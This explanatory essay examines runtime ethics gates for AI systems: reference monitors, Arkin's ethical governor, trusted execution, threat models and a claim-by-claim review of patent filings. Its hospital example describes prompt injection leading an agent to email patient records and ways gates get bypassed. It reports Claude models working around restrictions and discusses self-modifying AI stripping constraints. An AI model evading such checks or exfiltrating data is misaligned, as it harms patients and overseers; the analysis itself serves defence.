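# Runtime ethics gates in AI hardware: what the patents propose and what such gates can enforce

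## What a runtime ethics gate is and what it must withstand

A runtime ethics gate is a check that an AI system's output or action must pass before it takes effect. "Runtime" means that the check happens every time the system is about to do something, not during training or in an audit afterwards. The gate applies a written rule, called its policy, and stops any action that does not satisfy it. A gate is fail-closed if it also stops the action whenever the check crashes, times out or lacks the information to finish.

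In most designs, people write the policy in advance and the gate only compares actions with it, which is less than the word "ethics" suggests. Mazzocchetti (2026) describes a gate called Aegis in *Cryptographic Runtime Governance for Autonomous AI Systems*. The paper uses "ethics" for the rules that people write, "governance" for the machinery that binds the system to those rules, and "adjudication" for the later evidence that a particular action complied. Aegis makes compliance a condition of execution by sending all outputs through one publishing point, which blocks any that are forbidden. Mazzocchetti does not claim to have settled which rules are right. The patents work similarly. In Lee's US patent (2026), for example, a request that passes the check receives a short-lived token, called a permit, which it must present before it can reach a device or the network.

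### One request, from prompt to effect

Suppose a hospital runs an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to software that acts on the model's output. The agent can open files, query the patient database and send email. A clerk asks it to send the month's cardiology figures to an outside consultant. The agent attaches a spreadsheet with the names, birth dates and diagnoses of four hundred patients and addresses the email to the consultant's private account. Hospital policy forbids sending patient records to any outside address. The cause could be the clerk's loose wording, a mistake by the model, or prompt injection, where somebody has hidden an instruction in a document that the agent reads.

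The agent's software first combines the clerk's request with standing instructions and any relevant documents into a prompt. It passes the prompt to the inference program, which runs a trained model to produce outputs. This program runs on the server's main processor, often inside a virtual machine, one of several simulated computers that share the same hardware. Software called a hypervisor creates these virtual machines and keeps them apart.

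The model's arithmetic happens on an accelerator, a chip such as a GPU. A driver, the part of the operating system that handles the accelerator, puts commands into a queue in memory. It then signals that work is waiting by writing to an address on the chip, a write engineers call the doorbell. The accelerator fetches the commands, does the multiplications and leaves the result in memory. One pass through the model typically produces one token, a word or a piece of a word, so even a short email takes hundreds of passes.

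The accelerator also runs firmware, low-level software that operates the device. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's chips, describes how the Hopper generation starts up. The driver sends firmware to the chip, where a dedicated component checks the signatures before the firmware starts on the GPU's control processor. A chain of checks like this has to begin with a root of trust, a key or a piece of code fixed in the hardware that no software can rewrite.

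The spreadsheet has not been sent yet. The tokens return to the agent's software, which finds a tool call in them, a structured request to run the send-email function with a given recipient and attachment. The software runs the function, the mail program opens a connection, and the operating system passes the data to the network card. On some servers, the card has a data processing unit (DPU), a separate processor that can inspect and block traffic. The chain from the clerk's request to the email's departure is the execution path, and designers have proposed gates at several points along it.

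A trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and host operating system never hold, and detects tampering with that memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends this protection to the GPU and encrypts the link between the CPU and GPU. Without that mode, according to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025), an untrusted hypervisor can leak data moving between them. A TEE can also provide attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the running code, so that someone elsewhere can check the code before trusting it.

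### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a test for checks of this kind since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out a panel's solution, the reference monitor. This mechanism compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program or its user may do. It must always be invoked, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured.

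"Always invoked" means that every route out of the hospital goes through the gate. A check on the send-email function does not achieve this if the agent can also run shell commands, because a one-line command can upload the spreadsheet to a website. Exemptions also tend to weaken this condition. Under Anderson's rule, any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards, so a hospital that exempts its nightly backup job must hold the backup software to those standards too.

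The tamper-proof condition covers the policy as well as the code. If the list of approved recipients is a file on the server and the agent's account can write to it, the agent can add the consultant's address. The gate will then let the email through while working as designed.

A gate must be small for anyone to know that it is right in all cases. A gate that compares the recipient's domain with one list and the attachment's label with another might take a few hundred lines of code, and an engineer can work through every case. If the gate instead uses a second language model to assess whether the email looks harmful, no such analysis is currently possible. *Tether* (2026) presents an example of what is feasible now, a monitor for agents that type commands into a terminal. Its policy is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and the verified policy compiles directly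 into the running monitor. The evaluation covered 199 adversarial and 218 benign runs. However, a separate engine infers what each command would do, and a proof about the rules cannot show that this inference is correct.

Anderson applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times. It is worth checking any modern proposal for the same arrangement, a good hardware check alongside a large program that may bypass it.

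Two of the report's other judgements apply to AI gates almost unchanged. The panel saw little chance of making a system secure by retrofitting it. It also put little weight on failed break-in attempts, since they may reflect the attackers' lack of skill rather than the system's security.

The hospital's rule fits the 1972 scheme poorly in one respect. The agent may read the patient database and may send email, but it breaks the rule if it does one after the other, which a plain list of permissions does not capture. Newer monitors therefore keep track of earlier events. The one in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) sits where the agent calls its tools, and its decision can depend on which model call produced a message and which approvals came before the action.

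### The ethical governor

The reference monitor controlled access to classified files. The idea of putting moral rules at the same kind of bottleneck came from robotics. In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots, named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds. It sat between the software that chose the robot's actions and the hardware that carried them out, including its weapons.

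The governor first turned sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then tested the prohibitions, which came from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. A single violated prohibition blocked the shot. If none was violated, the governor checked for an obligation to engage, and without one the robot held its fire. Finally, it searched for the combination of weapon and release position that would do the least collateral damage, and it capped the permitted damage according to the target's military importance. When the governor blocked an action, it reported the violated rule to the planner.

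Arkin's team ran the design in simulation. In one scenario, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The cemetery counted as cultural property, so the governor suppressed the attack. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi. The governor selected a weapon release position that spared both buildings but risked a death in the taxi, because the policy allowed limited collateral damage for a target of that importance.

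The governor closely resembles a reference monitor, and even changes to its stored laws of war needed special two-key permission. Its weak point is its reliance on accurate input. The team assumed that the robot could tell combatants from civilians with a known degree of certainty, and called this a major assumption. If the sensors misidentify a civilian as a combatant, the governor applies the laws of war correctly to false information. The hospital's gate has the same weakness, since something has to recognise that the spreadsheet contains patient records before any rule about them can apply.

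### Why people want the check outside the model

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds that rules written into a model's instructions meet none of the reference monitor's three conditions. The hospital could take this simpler approach and add "never send patient records to outside addresses" to the standing instructions. But the model receives the instructions, the clerk's request and the spreadsheet's contents as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. A sentence hidden in a spreadsheet cell can therefore influence the model as much as the hospital's rule does. Nothing forces the model to consult the rule, and nobody can analyse a large neural network completely enough to show that it always will.

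Training can make violations rarer, but it does not guarantee that none will occur. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that its Claude models sometimes worked around restrictions on real websites, with what the company considers minimal impact. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* concludes that instructions shape behaviour, but enforcement belongs where software handles tool calls and network packets. Cloudflare sells network controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning does not depend on its products.

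*ConfGuard* (2026) describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant defence for agents. One of its examples, CaMeL, derives the plan from the trusted request alone and runs it in a restricted interpreter that tracks where each value came from. In the hospital example, a sentence hidden in the spreadsheet therefore could not add a step to the plan. CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under attack.

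In O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection*, an injected instruction leads a purchasing agent to approve an invoice for $1.2 million, but a fixed rule sets the limit at $50,000, so no payment request goes out. The rule works even if the model is completely fooled, but only when the action arrives in structured form, with the amount in its own field. An email's recipient address is also a separate field, but a clerk or an agent can paste patient records into the body as ordinary prose.

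Withholding credentials from the agent is another way to enforce the boundary. NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a runtime for agents, puts a supervisor outside the agent's process to check outbound requests. The supervisor also holds the real passwords and inserts them into a request only after it has passed the check. If the hospital's agent never has the mail server's password, code it writes for itself cannot log in there.

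A check outside the model may itself contain another model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks a flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Such a classifier can catch behaviour that no one wrote a rule for, but it is not small and analysable, as a reference monitor must be.

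Moving the check outside also leaves it with less information. The same spreadsheet, sent to the same consultant, might be lawful under a contract that the gate has no record of. *Kairos* (2026), which places its monitor where data enters and leaves the host, treats this as a general problem. Authorisation often depends on intent that nobody can specify in advance, so a monitor that can only allow or block will either block some legitimate work or let some attacks through. The decision cannot always be postponed. The agent's changes to a file can wait in a staging area until somebody approves or discards them, but an email to an outsider cannot be undone once it is sent.

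### Four parties

A gate may have to withstand tampering by the model, its user, the operator who administers the machine, or an owner with physical access to it. Each can reach different parts of the system, so a gate that stops one may do nothing to stop another.

A modest version of the hospital's gate is a separate program that runs on the server under its own account and is the agent's only route to the network. Whenever the agent tries to send an attachment to an outside address, the program shows the clerk a confirmation window. This works fairly well against the model, which can produce only text and tool calls and cannot write to the gate's files. If a hidden instruction in a document makes the agent try to send an attachment out, an attentive clerk will click "no".

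If the clerk is the one who wants the records out, the clerk can click "yes" and the gate fails without any fault in its code. Anderson's panel worried about this kind of "malicious user", a person with legitimate access to the system. The hospital can respond by giving the decision to a records officer, or by blocking on content without asking for confirmation. The clerk might then ask the agent to rename the columns or spread the list over twenty messages, and whether the gate blocks this depends on what its rule can detect.

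An operator, such as the hospital's system administrator or the cloud company that rents out the server, can stop the gate's process, edit its policy or start a second copy of the agent with no gate attached. The separate account does not prevent this, because the administrator controls every account. A TEE helps by putting the gate's code and policy into memory that the operator cannot read or alter. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic and the firm Pattern Labs list restricted operator access among the guarantees that a service provider should give. But a TEE protects only what runs inside it, and it does not force the email to pass through the gate. The operator can leave the gate untouched and send the spreadsheet from an ordinary mail program, unless a mail server under someone else's control rejects every message that lacks the gate's permit.

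The owner can open the case, replace the network card or try to read a key out of the chip. Anderson deliberately left the owner out, because the reference monitor presupposes physical security, authenticated users and protected communication lines. Other designs do treat the owner as an adversary. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks in each accelerator to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Each block checks a signed licence, and a fresh random number prevents anyone from replaying an old one. The blocks control whether the chip may be used, but they cannot inspect the contents of an email. The second part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) plans a tamper-evident enclosure around the hardware and separates the threat model for domestic oversight from those for verifying and enforcing an international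 treaty.

Most hospitals would not need that level of protection. The hospital wrote the policy, so if it also owns the server, it has every reason to keep the gate working. The owner becomes an adversary when someone else sets the rule. For example, a health regulator who suspects that the hospital's managers would switch the gate off cannot rely on a confirmation window on the hospital's server.

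## What a patent filing proves, and the filings so far

A hospital will rarely design its own gate. More likely, a vendor will offer one and describe it as patented. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. To get one, the inventor must describe something new in enough detail for a skilled engineer to build it. The patent office doesn't build the device, count how often it blocks the wrong email or try to break in, so a buyer can't tell from the patent how well the gate works or how secure it is.

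A buyer can still learn a good deal from a filing by reading it in the right order. The legal status comes first, because many of the "patents" in this field are only applications. Next are the independent claims, which stand alone and set the minimum a product must contain to infringe. The specification, the descriptive part, should come after the claims because it usually describes far more than they require. The last step is to look for a prototype or test data, in the filing or elsewhere.

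### Finding the status

People use the word "patent" loosely for several kinds of document.

| Document | How to recognise it | Has an examiner assessed it? | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional application | The patent office does not publish it, so usually only the applicant mentions it | No | An early filing date, if a full application follows in time |
| Published application | The number starts with a year, and the code is A1 | Perhaps not yet | What the applicant described and hopes to claim |
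| Granted patent | A plain serial number, such as US 12,608,476 or US 12,602,481, and the code B1 or B2 | Yes, and the examiner allowed the claims | A right to exclude others from what the claims cover |
| Defensive publication | It appears on a disclosure site, without an application number | No | A public record that can stop others from patenting the same idea |

Provisional applications, which the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has offered since 1995 as a cheap first step, cause the most confusion. According to USPTO's *Provisional Application for Patent*, they need no formal claims and examiners never assess them. The applicant may write "Patent Pending" on the invention for 12 months. The provisional then lapses unless the applicant has filed a full application or converted the provisional into one. An applicant who misses the deadline unintentionally has two more months to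 request the benefit of the provisional's filing date. The office warns that some invention promotion firms misuse the process and leave the inventor with no patent. A provisional gives a buyer no examined claims to read, and often no public text.

A published application has claims, but they are the ones the applicant hoped to get, and applicants often narrow them during examination to overcome an objection. A buyer should check the current claims and any rejections in Patent Center, the USPTO's online system, before relying on the published version.

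### What an examiner tests

*Rejection of Claims*, a section of the USPTO's manual for examiners (the MPEP), sets out the requirements a patent claim must meet. The invention must be eligible for a patent, which mainly excludes abstract ideas and laws of nature. It must also be useful, novel and not obvious to a skilled person who knows the earlier work, called the prior art. The specification must describe the invention clearly and enable others to make and use it. Examiners reject a claim if it is more likely than not to fail one of these tests, most often because of the prior art.

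Enablement is the patent requirement closest to a test of whether the invention works. USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement* explains that a skilled person must be able to make and use the invention without unreasonable experimentation. The applicant does not need a prototype or a commercially viable version. If everything else points towards enablement, an examiner may not reject the claim merely because there is no evidence that the invention works as described. The USPTO cites a case about a light amplifier, now known as a laser. Nobody had built one when the inventor, Gould, filed the application, and the court held that this alone was no reason to refuse a patent. The rule lets inventors file before they can afford to build anything, so somebody can hold a valid patent on a gate that has never been built.

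An invention does not have to resist attack to be patented, and the examiner does not try to unload the driver or replace the policy file. A claim may contain the words "tamper-proof" or "cannot be bypassed", but they limit the owner's rights and are not a finding that the inventor's own product resists attack. A rival product that attackers can bypass would arguably fall outside such a claim.

The enablement requirement limits very broad claims. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court struck down claims to a whole class of antibodies that the patent defined by what they did. The patent gave the structures of only 26 antibodies in a class that contained vastly more. "The more one claims, the more one must enable," the court wrote. A claim to any circuit that blocks unethical outputs would also define the circuit by its effect. If the specification described only how to compare an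 email's recipient with a list, a competitor could argue that it did not enable the other circuits the claim covered.

### Examples that nobody has run

Patent specifications often include examples, sometimes with figures. Some report real experiments. Others are prophetic examples, which the Federal Register's *Properly Presenting Prophetic and Working Examples in a Patent Application* (2021) describes as experiments that nobody has performed, with the results the inventor reasonably expects. Prophetic examples are lawful, and an inventor without a laboratory may have no other kind to offer.

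Verb tense helps a reader tell predicted results from actual ones. Under the USPTO manual, applicants should write prophetic examples in the present or future tense and keep the past tense for work they actually did. So "the gate blocks 99% of prohibited requests" may be a forecast, while "the gate blocked 99% of 5,000 prohibited requests" should be a result. Tense is only a clue, however. Fitzgerald and Morton (2021), in *USPTO Update*, a law firm's note, say that examiners do not normally question reported results, whether predicted or actual, but may do so if the wording raises doubt about whether the experiments took place.

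To interpret even a real test result for the hospital's gate, the buyer would want to know which attacks the testers tried, how many legitimate emails the gate blocked, and whether the testers worked for the inventor. A patent does not have to include any of this information.

### Why so many claims mention hardware

A records officer could do a gate's basic job by hand, which is a legal problem for the applicant because US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas. Under USPTO (2019) guidance, an examiner first asks whether a claim contains anything in the categories that count as abstract, including mathematical concepts and mental processes. If it does, the examiner asks whether the claim turns the idea into a practical application, such as a computer that works better. A claim that fails this test can still be eligible if it adds an inventive concept to the abstract idea.

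Applicants therefore have a reason to put hardware in the claim. Rewording "refuse requests that break the policy" as "a circuit withholds the doorbell write until a signed permit arrives" makes the claim sound like a machine rather than a thought. But adding an ordinary computer does not help much. According to the manual passage in BlueIron IP's *Particular Machine*, a general-purpose computer doing conventional things does not count as a "particular machine".

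Hardware is not required either. In *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, Kim (2025), the USPTO's deputy commissioner for patents, reminds examiners that software can improve a computer "just as hardware improvements can". The specification must explain the improvement, not merely assert it, and the claim must include the steps that produce it. Several of the court cases in the memo concern technology similar to a gate. Judges accepted claims on virus scanning and on monitoring a network for suspicious activity, but rejected claims on an email filter because they left out the features that the patent's owner credited with the improvement.

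The memo followed *Ex parte Desjardins*, a decision about a method for training a model on new tasks without losing what it had learned from earlier ones. A USPTO appeals panel held that the method was patent-eligible subject matter, but the same claims remained rejected as obvious, according to Morrison Foerster's *USPTO Director Signals Support for AI Patent Eligibility*.

Another application, from NVIDIA, shows how little a token mention of hardware can achieve. Prosecution Insights' *Neural Network-Based Language Restriction* reproduces an examiner's decision from spring 2026, the fifth in the case. NVIDIA claimed a processor with "one or more circuits" that prompt a language model to produce restricted text and then retrain the model to avoid it. The examiner treated the processor and circuits as generic tools and reasoned that a person could update a model's weight without a machine.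 The examiner also compared some of the dependent claims to teaching a class about confidential information, and found many of the claims obvious given two earlier filings. NVIDIA can still respond. NVIDIA's method changes the model during training, so it is not a runtime gate, but an examiner could apply the same reasoning to a gate whose claims name only a processor.

Hardware may appear in a claim because the gate's security depends on it or because a lawyer hoped it would satisfy the patent-eligibility test. A reader can tell which by asking what an attacker would gain if the same step ran in ordinary software. If the claim has "a processor" compare a request with a policy, the attacker would gain nothing, because ordinary software also runs on a processor. But if a separate circuit holds the only key that can open the path to the network, moving that key into software would put it within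 the operator's reach.

### Intel: comparing use with training

*Misuse Index for Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Computing Environments* (Anderson, Poonachandran and Doshi, 2019) describes a way to detect when people use a model for something its training data does not fit. Intel filed the application in February 2019, and the USPTO published it that June as US 2019/0197357.

The filing has three independent claims, one each for stored software, a method and an apparatus, and all three cover the same steps. The system maps the training data to how people are using the model. It uses policy thresholds to detect discrepancies between the two, classifies these as misuses and lists them in an index. The independent claims don't require the system to block any output. A product that wrote the list to a file and let every output through would contain everything they require, so the claimed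 system is closer to an audit log than to a gate.

The specification sounds more ambitious, suggesting that the index could help stop inappropriate uses and prevent future ones. Pausing appears in only three claims, all of them dependent, meaning that they add features to an earlier claim. In these three, the system only proposes a response, which can be a pause, a warning or a change to the policy thresholds, so a product that proposed nothing but warnings would also satisfy them.

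The dependent claims also cover ethics. Under them, the thresholds may reflect laws, company policies, cultural norms or "ethical expectations", and the system may survey users and adjust the thresholds according to their answers. This makes the rule easy to keep up to date, but it also lets users influence the standard by which the index is supposed to judge their use.

For hardware, the apparatus claim requires "one or more processors", which any computer has. A graphics processor appears only in dependent claims, as one of two options. According to the specification, the mechanism can run in memory, the operating system, the graphics driver, or a chip's firmware or circuitry, so an engineer could build all of it as an ordinary program.

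The Daily Upside's *Intel Goes After Responsible AI with Ethics Index Patent* gives the example of an airport, where using face recognition to identify every passenger might count as a major misuse, but matching pilots with their licences might be an exception. The mechanism suits cases like this, where somebody applies a model built for one purpose to another. It would do little about the hospital's spreadsheet. If Intel's system monitored a model trained to write office emails, an email to the consultant would look like normal use, whatever was attached.

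The application's current status is unclear, as searches by title and application number turn up neither a grant nor an abandonment. The Daily Upside's article, apparently from late 2023, describes Intel as still seeking the patent, so the company may have filed a related application later. Readers can check the status of application 16/287,313 in Patent Center.

### NVIDIA: steering the conversation

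In NVIDIA's application US 2024/0354319, *Runtime Alignment of Language Models in Conversational AI Systems and Applications*, Parisien, Cohen and colleagues propose a way to control what a chatbot may talk about. Their system defines the permitted paths through a conversation, called dialog flows, in a formal modelling language. It selects a flow based on the user's input and runs it with a language model to produce the reply.

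According to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Eyes AI Guardrails Patent as Chip Sales Soar*, the system summarizes the user's message and looks for a matching flow that a developer wrote in advance. If it finds one, it follows that flow; otherwise, it generates a new one that fits within the guardrails. The hospital might, for instance, write a flow for requests to share patient data, in which the assistant explains the policy and refers the clerk to the records office.

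The filing criticises fixed rules as unsuited to "the endless possibilities of user inputs" and proposes generating new flows to handle them. The outcome then depends on whether the system summarises the message correctly and generates a suitable flow. Engineers cannot inspect a generated flow in advance, as they can one written by a person. In the terms of the 1972 reference monitor, the design covers more cases but gives up some of the ability to analyse every one.

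NVIDIA has released working software, which is better evidence for this idea than the patent filing. All four inventors also co-wrote the paper on NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit. *NeMo Guardrails*, by Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, reports initial results with language models from several providers. Developers write the guardrails in a language called Colang. NVIDIA says they are for keeping a conversation on topic, preventing false or toxic replies, and limiting the risks when a model connects to outside systems. The toolkit also works with OpenAI's ChatGPT, which runs on someone else's servers, so the toolkit cannot depend on a special circuit in the customer's chip.

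The abstract of the patent application does not mention hardware, but an abstract does not define the legal scope. The independent claims in the published application still need to be checked to see what they require and whether they tie any step to a chip. Searches by number, title and inventor found no granted patent.

### Other company filings

The same kind of search, by title, number and inventor, finds a few related applications. The Daily Upside's *Intel Patent Could Help Build Security Trust in Enterprise AI* covers an Intel method for verifying that nobody has altered a model since its training. The method would detect an attacker replacing the hospital's model on a cloud server, but it wouldn't stop an unaltered model from sending the wrong email. A Bank of America application for validating a language model's outputs is closer to a gate. As of May 2026, the examiner had rejected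 it as obvious, according to Prosecution Insights' *Intelligent Steward Platform for Validation of Large Language Model (LLM) Outputs*. The patent office calls this a final rejection, but an applicant can pay for further examination, as NVIDIA did with its language restriction application.

These filings are examples, not a complete list. Finding the rest would require searching the relevant patent classes for terms that describe the mechanism, such as "policy", "inference" and "block", and searching separately under the names of the large cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may well have filings that searches for Intel's and NVIDIA's titles would miss.

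### The Quadzistor

The Quadzistor is a proposed coprocessor that would sit between an AI system and whatever the system controls. Its promoter is David Reichwein, founder of AI². *Software Begs…Hardware Enforces* (Reichwein, June 2026), a white paper, says the product rests on "two patented components", but it also describes the intellectual property as eight provisional applications, with a deadline of December 7, 2026 for filing full ones. Provisional applications are not patents, so the accurate term is "patent-pending", which Reichwein uses in *Closing the Authorization Gap* (2026). Filing full applications by the deadline would only put the design in the queue for examination.

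The technical claims are narrower than the marketing. Reichwein writes that the device does not interpret "nuance, ethics, or open-world intent" and does not solve alignment in general. People translate their policy into fixed functions beforehand, and the chip only evaluates those functions. The design has four. "Frame" covers limits in space and time, "algorithmic" covers the validity of the computation, "narrative" covers the fit with human purposes, and "resonance" covers consistency with the rest of the system. Each returns one of four values, which the design ranks as follows:

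inhibit ≤ conditional ≤ affirm ≤ null

"Null" means there is too little context to decide. The chip takes the lowest of the four results. It opens the gate if that result is "affirm", or if it is "conditional" and the action meets the conditions. A single "inhibit" therefore blocks the action, whatever the other functions return.

Reichwein works out the frame function in detail. For a robot that has to stay inside a safe zone, the chip uses the robot's position and the velocity commanded by the AI to calculate how long the robot would take to reach the boundary. If the limits were set at half a second and two seconds, a movement that would reach the boundary in three seconds would get "affirm", one that would take a second would get "conditional", and one that would take 0.3 seconds would get "inhibit". Because motors respond with a delay, the chip also accounts for every state the robot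 could reach during that delay and bases its answer on the worst one. This addresses a weakness in many gates, which is that circumstances can change between the check and the action. The rule is also simple enough for an engineer to analyse fully.

However, the ranking is flawed because "null" is supposed to be a safe hold but ranks highest, and the chip takes the lowest value. If the robot's position reading is missing, the frame function can return "null" while the other three return "affirm". The chip then takes "affirm", and the gate opens even though the robot's position is unknown. Reichwein acknowledges in the appendix that missing context does not override the other functions, but adds that a detected fault forces "inhibit". The gate is therefore fail-closed only if the chip treats a dead sensor as a fault. Ranking "null" below "conditional" would solve the problem.

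The security argument also sets too strong a condition, requiring the chip's internal state to be identical whatever the AI system sends it. A gate that literally met this condition could not register the request it has to judge, or log it. The design only needs to prevent the AI from changing the rules or reading the signing key. Reichwein proposes suitable means for this, including read-only memory for the rules.

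The policy is the difficult part for the hospital. An email has no position or velocity, so a rule about patient records would presumably belong under "narrative", and Reichwein gives no worked function for that. The evidence is also thin. *Closing the Authorization Gap* calls the framework "prototype-ready" and gives response times for an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, but reports no measurements. The white paper includes a log of a blocked decision, which it labels illustrative. Every check before the gate reads "within bounds", yet the gate halts the action, and no entry shows which limit the action exceeded. Under "external validation", the white paper cites a reply from Grok, xAI's chatbot.

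### Ninety-nine provisional applications

In March 2026, a user of the technology forum Hacker News announced an even larger portfolio. *We filed 99 patents for deterministic AI governance* (Genesalvatore, 2026) dates the first filing to January 10, 2026. All 99 are provisional applications, so the earliest will lapse in January 2027 unless full applications follow.

The argument behind them is that "a statistical disposition is not a security boundary". Training and instructions make a model less likely to misbehave, but a model that can still act can still do harm. Genesalvatore would therefore remove the model's ability to act and let it only submit proposed actions. A separate process would check each proposal against a table of constraints, which the post calls a constitution, and block any that violated them. The system would record every decision in a Merkle tree, a chain of digital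 fingerprints in which changing one entry changes the fingerprint at the top.

The gate runs as isolated software, which the server's administrator could still stop. The table of constraints also has a fingerprint, which would reveal a change to the rules if somebody compared it with a copy the attacker could not also replace. Genesalvatore offers no test results and does not say how many attacks the gate stops or how much it slows an agent down.

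Novelty could be the main obstacle if full applications follow, because the reference monitor, described in 1972, already covers the general idea. An applicant would have to claim something more specific, such as a new way of building the table or linking it to the log.

Genesalvatore also wants to write humanitarian restrictions into the patent claims, to keep the invention out of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and exploitation. This may have the opposite effect, because every limitation in a claim narrows what the patent covers. If a claim covers only gates for peaceful uses, a weapons maker who builds the same gate does not infringe it. An owner who wanted to stop the weapons maker would do better to claim the gate broadly and refuse to license it for weapons.

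### Eckes: ethics fixed in silicon

Christopher Eckes published the idea instead of claiming it in a patent. *The Hardware Imperative for AI Alignment* appears on Technical Disclosure Commons, a site where inventors place ideas on the public record. A disclosure there can count as prior art against later patent applicants, but no patent examiner reviews it. Eckes released the text under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it with attribution.

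Eckes argues that an AI system that optimises its own code will gradually remove ethical constraints in software because they slow it down. Eckes proposes building the constraints into the chip as fixed routes for data, so that harmful processing becomes "physically impossible to compute". The design draws on what Eckes calls the Dimensionally Extended Holographic Projection model, and it extends to quantum hardware.

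The concern about software is reasonable, since a program with permission to change its own code can change the checks in that code. Fixed circuits would be much harder to alter. But the abstract mentions no circuit, experiment or measurement, and it does not explain how a chip would detect harm. An accelerator does the same kinds of multiplication whether the agent is sending the cardiology spreadsheet to the hospital's own records office or to the consultant's private account. A circuit that blocked only one of these transfers would need information about who the recipient was and what the policy allowed, which the arithmetic does not provide.

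A rule fixed in silicon is also harder to change. If the hospital later signs a contract that allows the consultant to receive patient records, it would need a new chip, whereas it could change a software rule the same day.

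## A granted patent read claim by claim

Most of the filings so far are applications, provisionals or plain disclosures, but Yong Bok Lee, an inventor in Sheridan, Wyoming, has a granted patent. The USPTO issued US 12,608,476 B1 on April 21, 2026, less than five months after Lee filed the application on December 1, 2025. The title begins *Neural Override Verification and Constraint Architecture for Sovereign AGI Execution* and then names the driver, the firmware and the hypervisor as places for the gate. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, but Lee calls the term "an aspirational label" and writes that the system runs on conventional hardware and works with today's agents.

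An examiner assessed the patent's 26 claims on paper and did not test whether an email could get past the gate. Claim 1 describes the gate as a computer system, claim 23 describes nearly the same thing as a method, and claim 26 covers software that carries out the method. The rest are dependent claims, and most depend on claim 1.

### The coined names

Lee invented a name for nearly every component, and the claims make little sense until a reader has translated them.

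| Name in the patent | Plain function |
|---|---|
| Immutable Constraint Chain | A signed record of the agent's logic, made at deployment |
| Encrypted Logic Vault | An isolated, read-only area where the checks run |
| Behavioral Hash Validator | Condenses each request into a few values and compares them with the record made at deployment |
| Mission Identity Template | A machine-readable statement of what the agent is for |
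| Purpose Enforcement Kernel | Compares the agent's outputs with that statement |
| Recursive Moral Drift Monitor | Counts mismatches over time and suspends the agent if there are too many |
| Licensing gate | Checks the agent's licence and the required signatures |
| Immutable Arbitration Ledger | A log of permits and refusals |
| Override Signature Denial Engine | Blocks requests that resemble earlier refused ones |
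| Global Override Cascade Trigger | Sends a stop signal to all connected machines |
| Tier Arbitration Map | Routes disputed requests to arbitration |
| Scroll Ethics Filter | Labels the final output and may redact it |

Some terms are defined more broadly than their names suggest. The "encrypted" vault can be ordinary, unencrypted read-only memory. The "moral" drift monitor counts departures from the agent's stated mission, whatever that mission is, so an agent built to commit fraud would show no drift as long as it kept doing so.

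### The log and its proofs

When the operator deploys the agent, the system makes a record of the agent's logic and stores a commitment to that record in an append-only log, which accepts new entries and exposes any change to old ones. The commitment is typically a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the record. Any change to the record produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the record from the fingerprint.

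The technique comes from web security. Companies called certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites, and a system called Certificate Transparency records the certificates they issue in public logs. The current specification is *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, from the internet standards body IETF. Lee's gate relies on the same kinds of proof.

Take a log with only four entries, whose fingerprints are h1 to h4. The log combines them in pairs with a hash function H, and then combines the results:

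a = H(h1, h2)

b = H(h3, h4)

root = H(a, b)

This structure is a Merkle tree. The log's operator creates a signed head by signing the root together with the number of entries and the time. Changing any entry would change the root, so the signature would no longer match.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. If the hospital's agent is the third entry, the proof consists of h4 and a. The gate computes h3 from its own copy of the record, combines it with h4 to get b, combines a with b, and compares the result with the signed root. It doesn't need to download the whole log. The sample head in Lee's patent covers 1,820,394 entries, and a proof in a tree of that size needs at most 21 fingerprints, or 672 bytes if each is 32 bytes long.

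A consistency proof shows that a newer head extends an older one without changing it. Suppose the gate last checked the log when it had two entries and stored its root, a. The log now supplies b, and the gate checks that H(a, b) equals the new root. If the operator had replaced the first entry since then, the new root would no longer be built from a, and finding a false b that passes the check would be computationally infeasible.

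The gate also applies a freshness policy, which limits the age of the head so that an attacker can't use an old one to hide what has happened since. In Lee's example, the head is two seconds old when the system issues the permit, and the limit in the sample record is 60 seconds.

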